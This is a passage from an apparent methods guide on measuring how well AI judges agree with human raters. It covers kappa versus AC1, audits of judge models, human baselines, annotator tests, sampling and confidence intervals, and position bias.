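Several recent studies prefer AC1 because their labels are skewed. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared human and AI labels for whether a document is relevant to a search query, and most documents aren't. It split the data into clusters and found that kappa fell towards zero in those where nearly all the labels were the same, while AC1 still distinguished between them. One source for this view is *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), by Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet. It compared the two coefficients on 67 psychiatric patients, starting from the well-documented statistical problems with kappa.

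AC1 is useful when labels are skewed by design and the question is whether annotators confirm them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) built one set of 50 answer pairs in which one answer was meant to be better, and the annotators' initial preferences agreed in 49 of them. Kappa is a poor fit here because the set wasn't designed to test whether people could tell two kinds of item apart. But AC1 adds nothing to the raw count of 49 out of 50.

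The trouble with AC1 is that it hardly penalises a judge for ignoring the rare label. Compare the running judge with a useless one that accepts every answer:

| | Running judge, humans accept 100 | Running judge, humans accept 190 | Accept-everything judge, humans accept 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
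| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

AC1, like percent agreement, ranks the useless judge above the real one. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports a case where all the agreement fell on one label. Kappa was negative, while AC1 was almost equal to percent agreement.

This matters for tasks such as screening papers for a literature review, where few papers are relevant and missing one is a serious error. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa, but sensibly also reports "lost evidence", the number and share of relevant studies that the model excludes. A model that excluded every paper could have an excellent AC1, but its lost evidence would be 100%.

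AC1 values also shouldn't be read on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they aren't comparable with kappas. In the table, the scale would rate the judge's agreement on the same 200 answers as "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

When an AI judge is tested against human labels, J or balanced accuracy summarises the judge better than kappa, which also reflects the particular set of answers. AC1 adds little to percent agreement when labels are very skewed, which is when researchers tend to use it.

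### An audit of 21 judges

The largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa for AI judges comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026. The models ranged from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then among the newest. Their 541,000 verdicts also cover tests of consistency and bias. For agreement, each judge worked through three benchmarks at temperature 0:

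- MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairwise comparisons labelled by people according to preference
- JudgeBench, with 350 items in areas such as maths and coding, labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer

On MT-Bench, percent agreement (which the audit calls "exact match") ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than percent agreement for every judge, and 38.6 points lower on average. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

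Judges also changed places between benchmarks. These are some of the kappas, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
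| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Minimax M2.7 rose 12. Ranks exaggerate some of these shifts, since fifth and seventeenth place on MT-Bench are only 0.035 apart. But the gap on JudgeBench is large, where Llama matched the correct label only 66% of the time and Minimax 87%. A judge can apparently predict which answer people will like without being able to tell which one is correct.

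The audit switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, to keep the comparison even. Reasoning probably helps most with maths and coding, so the JudgeBench ranking might be different with reasoning fully enabled.

### Testing the audit's explanation

Norman and colleagues say the MT-Bench gap is what correcting for chance should produce. The benchmark has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), which they describe as balanced, so two raters guessing at random would agree about a third of the time. They conclude that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

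The arithmetic doesn't work. With a baseline of one third, 85% agreement gives:

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78

For 85% agreement to give 0.48, blind raters would have to agree about 71% of the time, which would require very unbalanced labels. When two raters use the labels at similar rates, balanced labels lower expected agreement, contrary to the audit's claim that they raise it.

More likely, the two statistics cover different items. Like Zheng and colleagues, the audit computes exact match only on comparisons that humans did not call a tie. Its appendix gives this rule for exact match but not for kappa, which it describes only as using the standard formula for two raters. It also lists the MT-Bench labels as first, second and tie, so kappa seems to include the ties.

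An invented set of 100 comparisons shows how much difference this would make. Humans call 20 of them ties, and the judge never does:

| | Judge: first | Judge: second | Judge: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: first | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Human: second | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| Human: tie | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Without the human ties, the judge matches 68 of 80 verdicts, so exact match is 85%. With them, it matches 68 of 100. Expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, which gives:

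kappa = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

That is very close to the audit's 0.48. If kappa also left out the ties, it would be 0.70. Correcting for chance therefore accounts for 15 of the 38 points between 85% and 0.47, and adding the ties back accounts for the other 23.

Three other figures fit this explanation. The first is from the original MT-Bench study, where GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time when ties were counted. Correcting for a baseline of one third gives 0.49. The audit's baseline may therefore be about right, but it should be paired with an agreement of roughly 65%.

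RewardBench, which has no ties, provides a check. With two labels in random order, chance agreement is one half, so kappa should be twice the exact match minus 1. GPT-5.4's exact match of 0.940 predicts a kappa of 0.880, and its actual kappa is 0.879. For all 21 judges, the prediction is within about four points of the actual kappa.

The appendix also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which equals kappa on RewardBench but is 0.005 to 0.020 lower on MT-Bench for every judge. Alpha falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates, as they would if the judges declared ties more or less often than humans. In the invented table the difference is about 0.01. A preference for one position could also cause the difference, but it appears even for judges with almost no such preference.

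All this is an inference, because the paper doesn't publish the table of counts for each judge, and only those counts or the verdicts themselves could confirm or refute it. If it is right, the audit's kappas are still valid measures of agreement on three labels, and its rankings are still correct. But its gap of 34 to 41 points doesn't measure how much chance inflates percent agreement, so it doesn't justify converting an 85% agreement reported elsewhere into a kappa of 0.48.

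### Safety judges that almost always agree

Very skewed labels are common in safety testing, because most answers from a well-behaved model are safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges answer six yes/no questions about GPT-4o-mini's responses, such as whether the response was safe and whether it refused the request. One group of 300 requests asked for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as estimating someone's credit score. Another 56 concerned violence, crime and similar dangers. The team also translated everything into five other languages. They measured whether the judges agreed with each other and whether each judge agreed with itself, but not whether the judges agreed with people.

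Almost none of the responses to the regulated-advice requests were refusals. Command-A, one of the judges, gave the same verdict on refusal across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. Another judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every response safe in every language, so its agreement with itself was 100%. Its alpha was undefined because alpha divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when there is only one label.

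Alpha is also unstable in such data. The six judges agreed about refusals 99.77% of the time in English and 99.19% in Telugu, but alpha was 0.40 in English and 0.05 in Telugu. When refusals are this rare, a few verdicts determine alpha. The requests about violence drew many refusals, and alpha for refusal on those requests was about 0.9 in every language, even though raw agreement was lower, at around 95%.

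On the safety question, the judges agreed on 74% of the verdicts about regulated advice in English, yet alpha was −0.04. The paper attributes this kind of pattern to label imbalance, but here one judge also disagreed with the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. It agreed with the other judges only 45% of the time on average, while the paper's pairwise figures imply that the other five agreed with one another about 93% of the time.

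One judge who consistently disagrees with the others can make alpha negative, even if no verdict is random. If five judges called every response safe and a sixth called every response unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time and alpha would be about −0.20. So a coefficient near zero can come from a few scattered disagreements about a rare label, as with refusals, or from two incompatible ideas of what "safe" means. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together. This would reveal a problem in both cases, but readers would need the counts of each judge's yes and no verdicts to tell which one it was.

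### What a report should state

Researchers who report agreement between a judge and humans should also report how often the humans and the judge used each label. Without these frequencies, a reader can't tell whether 89% agreement is better or worse than the judge would get by accepting everything.

The report should also say what happened to ties, abstentions and unreadable verdicts. If it gives two statistics, both should cover the same items, or the report should say how many items each one covers. In the three-label example above, writing "85% agreement on 80 comparisons, kappa 0.47 on 100" would have prevented the confusion.

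The most useful thing to report is the full table of counts that Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, which machine-learning researchers call a confusion matrix. For the judge at the start of this section, it fits in three sentences: "Humans accepted 190 of 200 answers. The judge accepted 171 of those 190 and 3 of the other 10. There were no ties or missing verdicts." A reader can calculate every statistic in this section from these counts. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the reader can also calculate percent agreement and kappa for a set with a different share of good answers.

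## When human raters disagree, and how many labels are needed

The examples so far used one human verdict per answer. But raters often disagree about the same answer, so anyone calibrating a judge first has to decide whose verdict it should match.

### One rater, a majority, an expert or all the votes

Suppose three people grade the same 100 answers. They all agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. Two AI judges each match the majority on 80 answers. All 20 of Judge X's disagreements with the majority are on split answers, while all 20 of Judge Y's are on unanimous ones.

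| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority, all 100 answers | 80% | 80% |
| Matches the majority, 70 unanimous answers | 100% | 71% |
| Matches the majority, 30 split answers | 33% | 100% |
| Matches a rater picked at random, all 100 answers | 83% | 70% |

Judge Y disagrees with all three people on 20 answers, while Judge X always agrees with at least one of them. A developer who had only the majority labels would miss this difference and think the judges equally good. The last row shows the difference because it uses every vote.

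A developer could also ask an expert to rule on the 30 split answers. Depending on the rulings, Judge X's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and Judge Y's from 50% to 80%.

Using one rater throughout is the cheapest option. This makes sense if the judge is meant to stand in for that person. Otherwise, the developer can't tell the judge's mistakes from the rater's own mistakes and quirks.

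The right choice depends on whether the labels record correctness or preference. If two people disagree about whether an answer to a clear question is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and an expert or a reference answer can settle the matter. If they disagree about which answer they like better, neither has to be wrong, and an expert has no special authority over their tastes. A majority vote then only shows which taste is more common. A judge can also do well on one kind of label and badly on the other. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench's preference labels and twentieth on JudgeBench's correctness labels.

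Whichever standard a developer chooses, they can easily keep the individual votes and report the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and split answers. *Beyond correlation* (2024) similarly recommends grouping results by how uncertain the human labels are, because a single overall correlation can hide important errors in the machine's labels.

### The human baseline

When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them, so researchers compare judge-human agreement with human-human agreement. In the example, two raters agree on all 70 unanimous answers and, on average, on a third of the 30 split ones, so their agreement rate is 80%. Judge X agrees with a random rater 83% of the time, slightly more often than another rater would, while Judge Y does so 70% of the time, which is less often. A judge that always sided with the majority would reach 90%, the highest possible score.

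For Han and colleagues, the baseline was the average kappa of 0.801 among the three people who scored their 1,994 answers. To decide how close a judge had to come, the team put it in a group with the three humans and calculated a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − humans' average kappa) / standard deviation of the human-human kappas

They called a judge "human-like" if its z-score was between −1 and 1, and 23 of the 54 judges qualified. They called another four, which scored above 1, "super-consistent". The humans' average in this formula depends on which judge is in the group, so the z-scores can't be calculated from 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that figure, but a z-score of +0.61.

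This criterion is weak because three raters form only three pairs, and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is unreliable. If all three pairs happened to agree equally well, the standard deviation would be close to zero and hardly any judge would count as human-like. One careless rater would widen the band and let weaker judges qualify. The results also depend on the cutoff. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, only 18 judges would have made the top tier, and with 1.96, 33 would have.

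A human baseline also depends on who the raters are. Han and colleagues hired people with degrees and relevant expertise, trained them on model examples and required them to reach 80% accuracy on a 350-task pilot before continuing. With untrained raters, the baseline would probably have been lower and easier for an AI judge to reach.

Some comparisons with a human baseline favour the judge because they set its agreement with the raters' majority vote against the raters' agreement with each other. A majority vote cancels out some of the raters' individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single rater is. For example, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five experts labelled 135 items for each of three judging tasks. The judges' kappas with the experts' majority vote were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range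 of the kappas between pairs of experts.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with a human consensus. Two people read 64 chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis and answered seven yes/no questions about each, such as whether it validated a delusion. The kappa between the two raters over these 448 verdicts was 0.80. They then discussed every disagreement and settled on one label for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with this consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56.

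Gemini's 0.75 measures its agreement with the consensus, so it is not directly comparable to the human 0.80, which measures the raters' agreement with each other. Whenever the raters disagreed, the consensus label matched one of them, so on average each rater disagreed with the consensus half as often as with the other rater. That would give a human kappa of around 0.90 against the consensus, which is a fairer comparison for Gemini's 0.75.

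### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas still leaves open how small a shortfall is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. For categories such as pass and fail, it works like this:

1. Set aside one rater, say Ann.
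2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters agree with the judge and what share agree with Ann. Whichever has the larger share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge wins or ties, and the share on which Ann wins or ties.
4. Subtract a margin from Ann's share, to allow for the judge being cheaper. The margin is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts.
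5. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share exceeds Ann's reduced share by more than luck would explain.
6. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

Suppose that out of 100 items, the judge wins 12, Ann wins 16 and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.84 and Ann's is 0.88. If Ann is an expert, a margin of 0.2 reduces her share to 0.68. The judge then leads by 0.16, or about three standard errors, which is enough to beat her. If she is a crowd worker, the margin is 0.1 and her share drops only to 0.78. The judge then leads by 0.06, or 1.1 standard errors, which isn't enough.

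The same verdicts can therefore pass or fail depending on the margin. The margin is widest for experts, which makes sense given their cost, but developers often hire experts precisely because mistakes are serious. A judge can pass while being a little worse than every expert, so a pass means the judge is good enough given its price.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some version of the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, despite GPT-4's famous result there. Its sample had only 120 items, and each of the three experts labelled about 82 of them. A small sample makes the test harder to pass, so this failure doesn't prove the judges were bad.

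The team also proved that a judge can get a perfect score on their measure of advantage over the raters by always giving the majority vote. So although the test uses every individual's labels, it rewards a judge for siding with the majority.

### A version for scattered labels

The original test needs the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. It uses the bootstrap, which simulates repeating a study by drawing items at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, so some items appear more than once and others not at all.

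For each drawn item, the test picks three human labels at random and replaces one with the judge's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones. By default, the mixed labels may have up to 10% more disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The judge passes if the drop in alpha stays within the limit in at least 95% of the resampled sets.

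Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, alpha among the three human labels was 0.90, and replacing one of them with a judge's label lowered it to 0.61 or less.

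High human agreement can make the test very strict. On one set of image captions, the human alpha was 0.87, so the allowed loss was only 0.013. Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered alpha by about 0.02 and failed.

Low human agreement causes the opposite problem, because the allowed loss grows with disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images or speech. When people agree so little, a developer can learn almost nothing about the judge from a pass.

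### When more than one label is right

Both tests treat what raters have in common as the signal and the rest as noise. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that some items have more than one correct label, which they call indeterminacy. The item or the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may disagree on principle about what counts as toxic or helpful.

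Most labelling tasks use forced choice, so a rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment must still pick one. The judge faces the same choice and may pick the other. An evaluator will count this as an error, even if the judge understood the comment exactly as the humans did.

The alternative is to let raters tick every label they find reasonable, a selection Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 comments, 30 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly not, and 30 could reasonably go either way. Raters who must pick one label mark the ambiguous comments "not toxic".

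| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic (30) | Flags all 30 | Flags 15 |
| Clearly not toxic (40) | Flags none | Flags none |
| Ambiguous (30) | Flags all 30 | Flags none |
| Matches the forced choice | 70% | 85% |
| Gives a label that people find reasonable | 100% | 85% |

Forced-choice labels would lead a developer to pick Judge Q, which misses half of the clearly toxic comments. Judge P makes no clear mistake.

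Which judge is better depends on which comments the website wants to remove. If it wants to remove every comment that people could reasonably call toxic, it should remove 60 of the 100. Judge P then makes the right decision on all 100 comments and Judge Q on only 55. If the website wants to remove only the clearly toxic ones, Judge Q is right on 85 and Judge P on 70. The developer has to decide what to do with ambiguous comments, but forced-choice labels don't show which comments those are.

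Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice label as the result of which labels the rater would endorse on careful thought, any slip of attention, and how the rater picks when several labels seem reasonable. Two datasets can therefore have identical forced-choice labels for different reasons. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, 30% may firmly believe it is, or all the raters may find both labels reasonable and 30% happen to pick "toxic". The model makes the simplifying assumption that all raters make slips at the same rate on any given item.

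The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the difference on a typical task may be much smaller.

Adding a "maybe" option to a yes/no question, and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, captures the same information as a response set. It takes little extra effort, so it seems worth doing whenever a pilot shows many split votes.

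### Agreeing as often as a human, but making different mistakes

A more basic objection to any human baseline is that an AI judge may agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make very different mistakes from theirs.

Suppose two people grade answers as pass or fail, and each gets a random 10% wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. An AI judge also gets 10% wrong, but only because it rejects every good answer laid out as a table. It too agrees with each person 82% of the time, so it meets the human baseline. If a new model puts twice as many of its good answers in tables, the judge's pass rate falls by ten points, while the human pass rate stays the same.

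Agreement can also rise because people and the judge favour the same fluent but wrong answers. Omar and colleagues concede that their test cannot detect errors the judge shares with the humans.

One reply is that these tests only address whether a judge can replace a person, and doing so causes no further harm if both make the same mistakes. This reply holds for shared mistakes, but not for the judge that rejects tables, because people don't make that mistake.

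Another reply is to check the test on data with known correct labels. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, has both human labels and correct labels for small photographs. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can work. But the shared or systematic mistakes that the objection is about are unlikely when the task is to name the object in a photo, and most tasks that people give to AI judges have no recorded correct answers.

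Testing subgroups separately is a more direct response. DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, records the raters' age, education, gender and race, which define 13 groups. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, four judges passed. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A developer could also split answers by type, and would catch the judge that rejects tables by checking answers with tables separately. However, someone has to think of the right split first.

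### Choosing the items and collecting the labels

The simplest calibration set is a random sample of the answers the judge will grade. Agreement figures from this sample apply to those answers without adjustment. But if one verdict is rare, the sample will contain few examples of it.

A stratified sample fixes this by taking a set number of items from each group. Suppose the judge has accepted 9,000 of 10,000 answers and rejected 1,000, and people label 100 from each group. They accept 90 of the answers that the judge accepted and 30 of those it rejected. The developer then has to reweight the results, because each accepted answer in the sample stands for 90 answers and each rejected one for only ten:

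| | Raw sample of 200 | Reweighted to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Without reweighting, the developer would think the judge catches 88% of bad answers, when it catches only 44%. The estimate is too high because the raw sample contains only ten of the 900 bad answers among the 9,000 the judge accepted. Each of these ten has a large weight, so the corrected specificity is imprecise. The same reweighting applies when developers stratify by topic or by the model that wrote the answer.

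Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In the MT-Bench study, people who disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases after reading its explanation. If a judge and a rater disagree on 20% of answers and the rater switches to the judge's verdict on a third of those, agreement rises from 80% to about 87% without the judge getting better. Some of these changes may correct the rater's mistakes, but a developer can't assume that.

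Reviewing only the disagreements has a similar effect. Any label that changes will then change in the judge's favour, and nobody checks the answers that the judge and the rater both graded wrongly. A fairer review would also include some answers they agreed on, again with the judge's verdict hidden.

### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa calculated from a sample is only an estimate, and the bootstrap shows how far it might be off. In the running example, we draw 200 answers at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculate kappa from their human and judge verdicts. We repeat this several thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the kappas. The range of those left is a 95% interval.

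A smaller set of 50 answers illustrates the effect of sample size. Humans accept 25, and the judge accepts 22 of those and 7 of the other 25. Agreement is again 80% and kappa is 0.60.

| Labelled answers | Kappa | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

With 50 answers, the judge's agreement with the human labels could be anywhere from "fair" to the top of "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the interval's width. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 950 answers.

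These figures apply to evenly split labels. In the earlier set, where humans accepted 190 of 200 answers, the interval is nearly twice as wide as in the balanced set of the same size, because it depends heavily on the ten rejected answers.

Related items also make a calibration set less informative than it looks. The 448 verdicts that Reese and colleagues collected all came from replies to 16 simulated users. If a judge misunderstands one user's delusion, it may get several verdicts wrong. A bootstrap should resample whole users, with all their verdicts, because resampling single verdicts would make the confidence interval too narrow.

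Fewer labels may be enough for a pass/fail decision. Omar and colleagues found that, among judges that passed their test with 300 items, the median judge needed only 111. They also found that three human labels per item made the best use of raters' time, with only modest gains from using more. At about 100 items, though, the interval for a kappa of 0.60 still extends about 0.15 in each direction. The number of labels needed for a corrected pass rate depends on the judge's error rates.

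When the budget is tight, one label per item is enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with a typical person. A second and third label on some of the items will provide the human baseline, which is how often people agree with each other.

### Tuning the prompt and changing the judge

Developers often use human labels both to improve the judge's prompt and to test it, and they need separate items for each. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on the same 50 answers, and all ten have a true kappa of 0.60. Each estimate will have a standard error of about 0.11. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.77 on average. The real effect would be smaller, because estimates made on the same answers tend to err in the same direction, but the best prompt's score would still be too high.

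The same effect may explain part of a result in *AltRA-Test*. When Omar and colleagues counted a judge as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed, the number of passing combinations rose from 71 to 95. Some judges probably did improve with a better prompt, but each extra attempt also gave a judge another chance to pass by luck.

Reese and colleagues used three of their 19 simulated users to train the raters and rewrite criteria on which the raters disagreed, and tested the judges only on the other 16. Keeping test items private also helps. Calderon and colleagues warn that models may have seen public datasets such as MT-Bench during training.

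A developer who switches judge models needs to repeat the check against human labels, even if the new model is more capable. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.862 with the human scores and made the top tier. The newer GPT-5-chat had a correlation of 0.809 and missed the top tier.

Changing the judge may matter less if the aim is only to rank models. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 models for harmful social behaviour, such as flattering users or posing as a replacement for human company. Switching the judge to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the ranking (Spearman correlation of at least 0.96). But anyone who reports the violation rate itself, such as Grok 4.7's 13.8%, would still need to compare the new judge with human labels.

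Rechecking takes little work because the developer can reuse the human labels. The developer reruns the judge on the old calibration set and looks at the verdicts that changed. Suppose a new judge changes 24 of its 200 verdicts, correcting eight mistakes and making 16 new ones. Agreement falls from 80% to 76%. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the drop might be luck, and the developer would need more labels to find out. The old labels also become less useful if the answers being graded have changed, for example because newer models write differently, and people then need to label a fresh sample.

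## Position bias

When a judge has position bias, a model can win or lose because of where its answer appears in the prompt. Developers can test for this without human labels by swapping the two answers and running the judge again.

### Directional bias and flip rate

A swap test measures flip rate and directional bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places. Directional bias is how far the share of wins going to the answer shown first, counted over both orders, departs from one half. Each answer is shown first once, so a judge with no position preference picks the first answer 50% of the time. A judge that picks it 60% of the time has a directional bias of 0.10.

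Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers, 20 of which are close. On the 80 clear pairs, both judges pick the better answer in either order. On the close pairs, one judge always picks the first answer and the other picks at random.

| | Always picks the first | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for the first answer, out of 200 verdicts | 120 | about 100 |
| Directional bias | 0.10 | about 0 |
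| Flip rate | 20% | about 10% |
| Verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated | 0% | about 10% |

The coin-tossing judge flips only about half of the close pairs, because two tosses have an even chance of naming the same winner.

A judge can have zero directional bias and still be affected by the order of the answers. If 20 of 100 pairs are close, the judge could always pick the first answer shown in ten of them and the second in the other ten. Swapping the order would then change its verdict on 20% of all pairs, but the two preferences would cancel out in the directional bias.

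If there are no ties, directional bias is half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position both times and the share on which it picks the second position both times. It is therefore at most half the flip rate.

### Early findings

In the MT-Bench swap test, Zheng and colleagues used pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question. GPT-4's flip rate was 35%. It favoured the first position in 30% of cases and the second in 5%, so its directional bias, leaving ties aside, was about 0.125. Claude-v1 favoured the first position in 75% of cases. These pairs were a hard test, and the team found that the bias almost disappeared when the two models differed a lot in quality.

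Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that position bias is easy to exploit. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in this early literature at 25% to 50%.

### Four studies from 2026

Recent studies disagree about how much of this bias is left.

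Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found directional biases on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Thirteen judges were at or below 0.05. Among the 16 judges tested for flip rate, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that position bias had almost disappeared from current language models. They used 439 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response from public datasets. Their measure, the excess, is the flip rate minus the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent again. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the excess was at most 6 per 100 pairs. For the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 37 for one and 21 for the other.

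The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are ordinary language models that their developers retrained to output probabilities. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24, although the prompt told them to ignore the order of the answers.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, found much more instability. They inserted the same advertisement at different places in a chatbot's answer and asked eight leading models to compare the versions in pairs. The models answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally, and could call a tie. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the order of the two versions was reversed. Grok 4.1, the most consistent judge, still changed 24.4% of its verdicts.

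The most extreme case comes from *BayesJudge* (2026), in which Zhang, Meng and colleagues asked three small models to compare summaries of the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order of the summaries changed. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one. The other 113 fit neither pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on only 142 pairs, with a weaker lean towards the second position.

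### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Lukassen and colleagues subtract random changes, while the flip rates in the other studies include them. Two of the 2026 judges Lukassen and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 9% of their verdicts when the same prompt was repeated. A judge with that much noise and an excess of 6 percentage points would have an ordinary flip rate of about 15%. Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so their figures can't separate the effect of order from noise.

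The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because three judges appear in both the audit and the advertising study:

| Judge | Directional bias on MT-Bench | Directional bias on advertisements | Flip rate on advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 24% to 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 28% to 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | about 0.01 | 13% to 23% |

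(The advertising figures are for overall preference. Each range covers two conditions, one with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and one without the label.)

Claude and Gemini hardly favoured either position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured whichever advertising answer came second. GPT-5.4 showed a directional bias on MT-Bench that nearly disappeared on the advertisements. Even so, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on up to 23% of the advertising pairs, which a developer who measured only directional bias would have missed.

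The closeness of the two responses in each pair probably matters most. The advertising pairs contain the same answer and advertisement and differ only in where the advertisement appears, so a judge has little else to judge by. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the typed decision models. Across most of their bias tests, including the position test, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% flipped when the probability was above 0.9.

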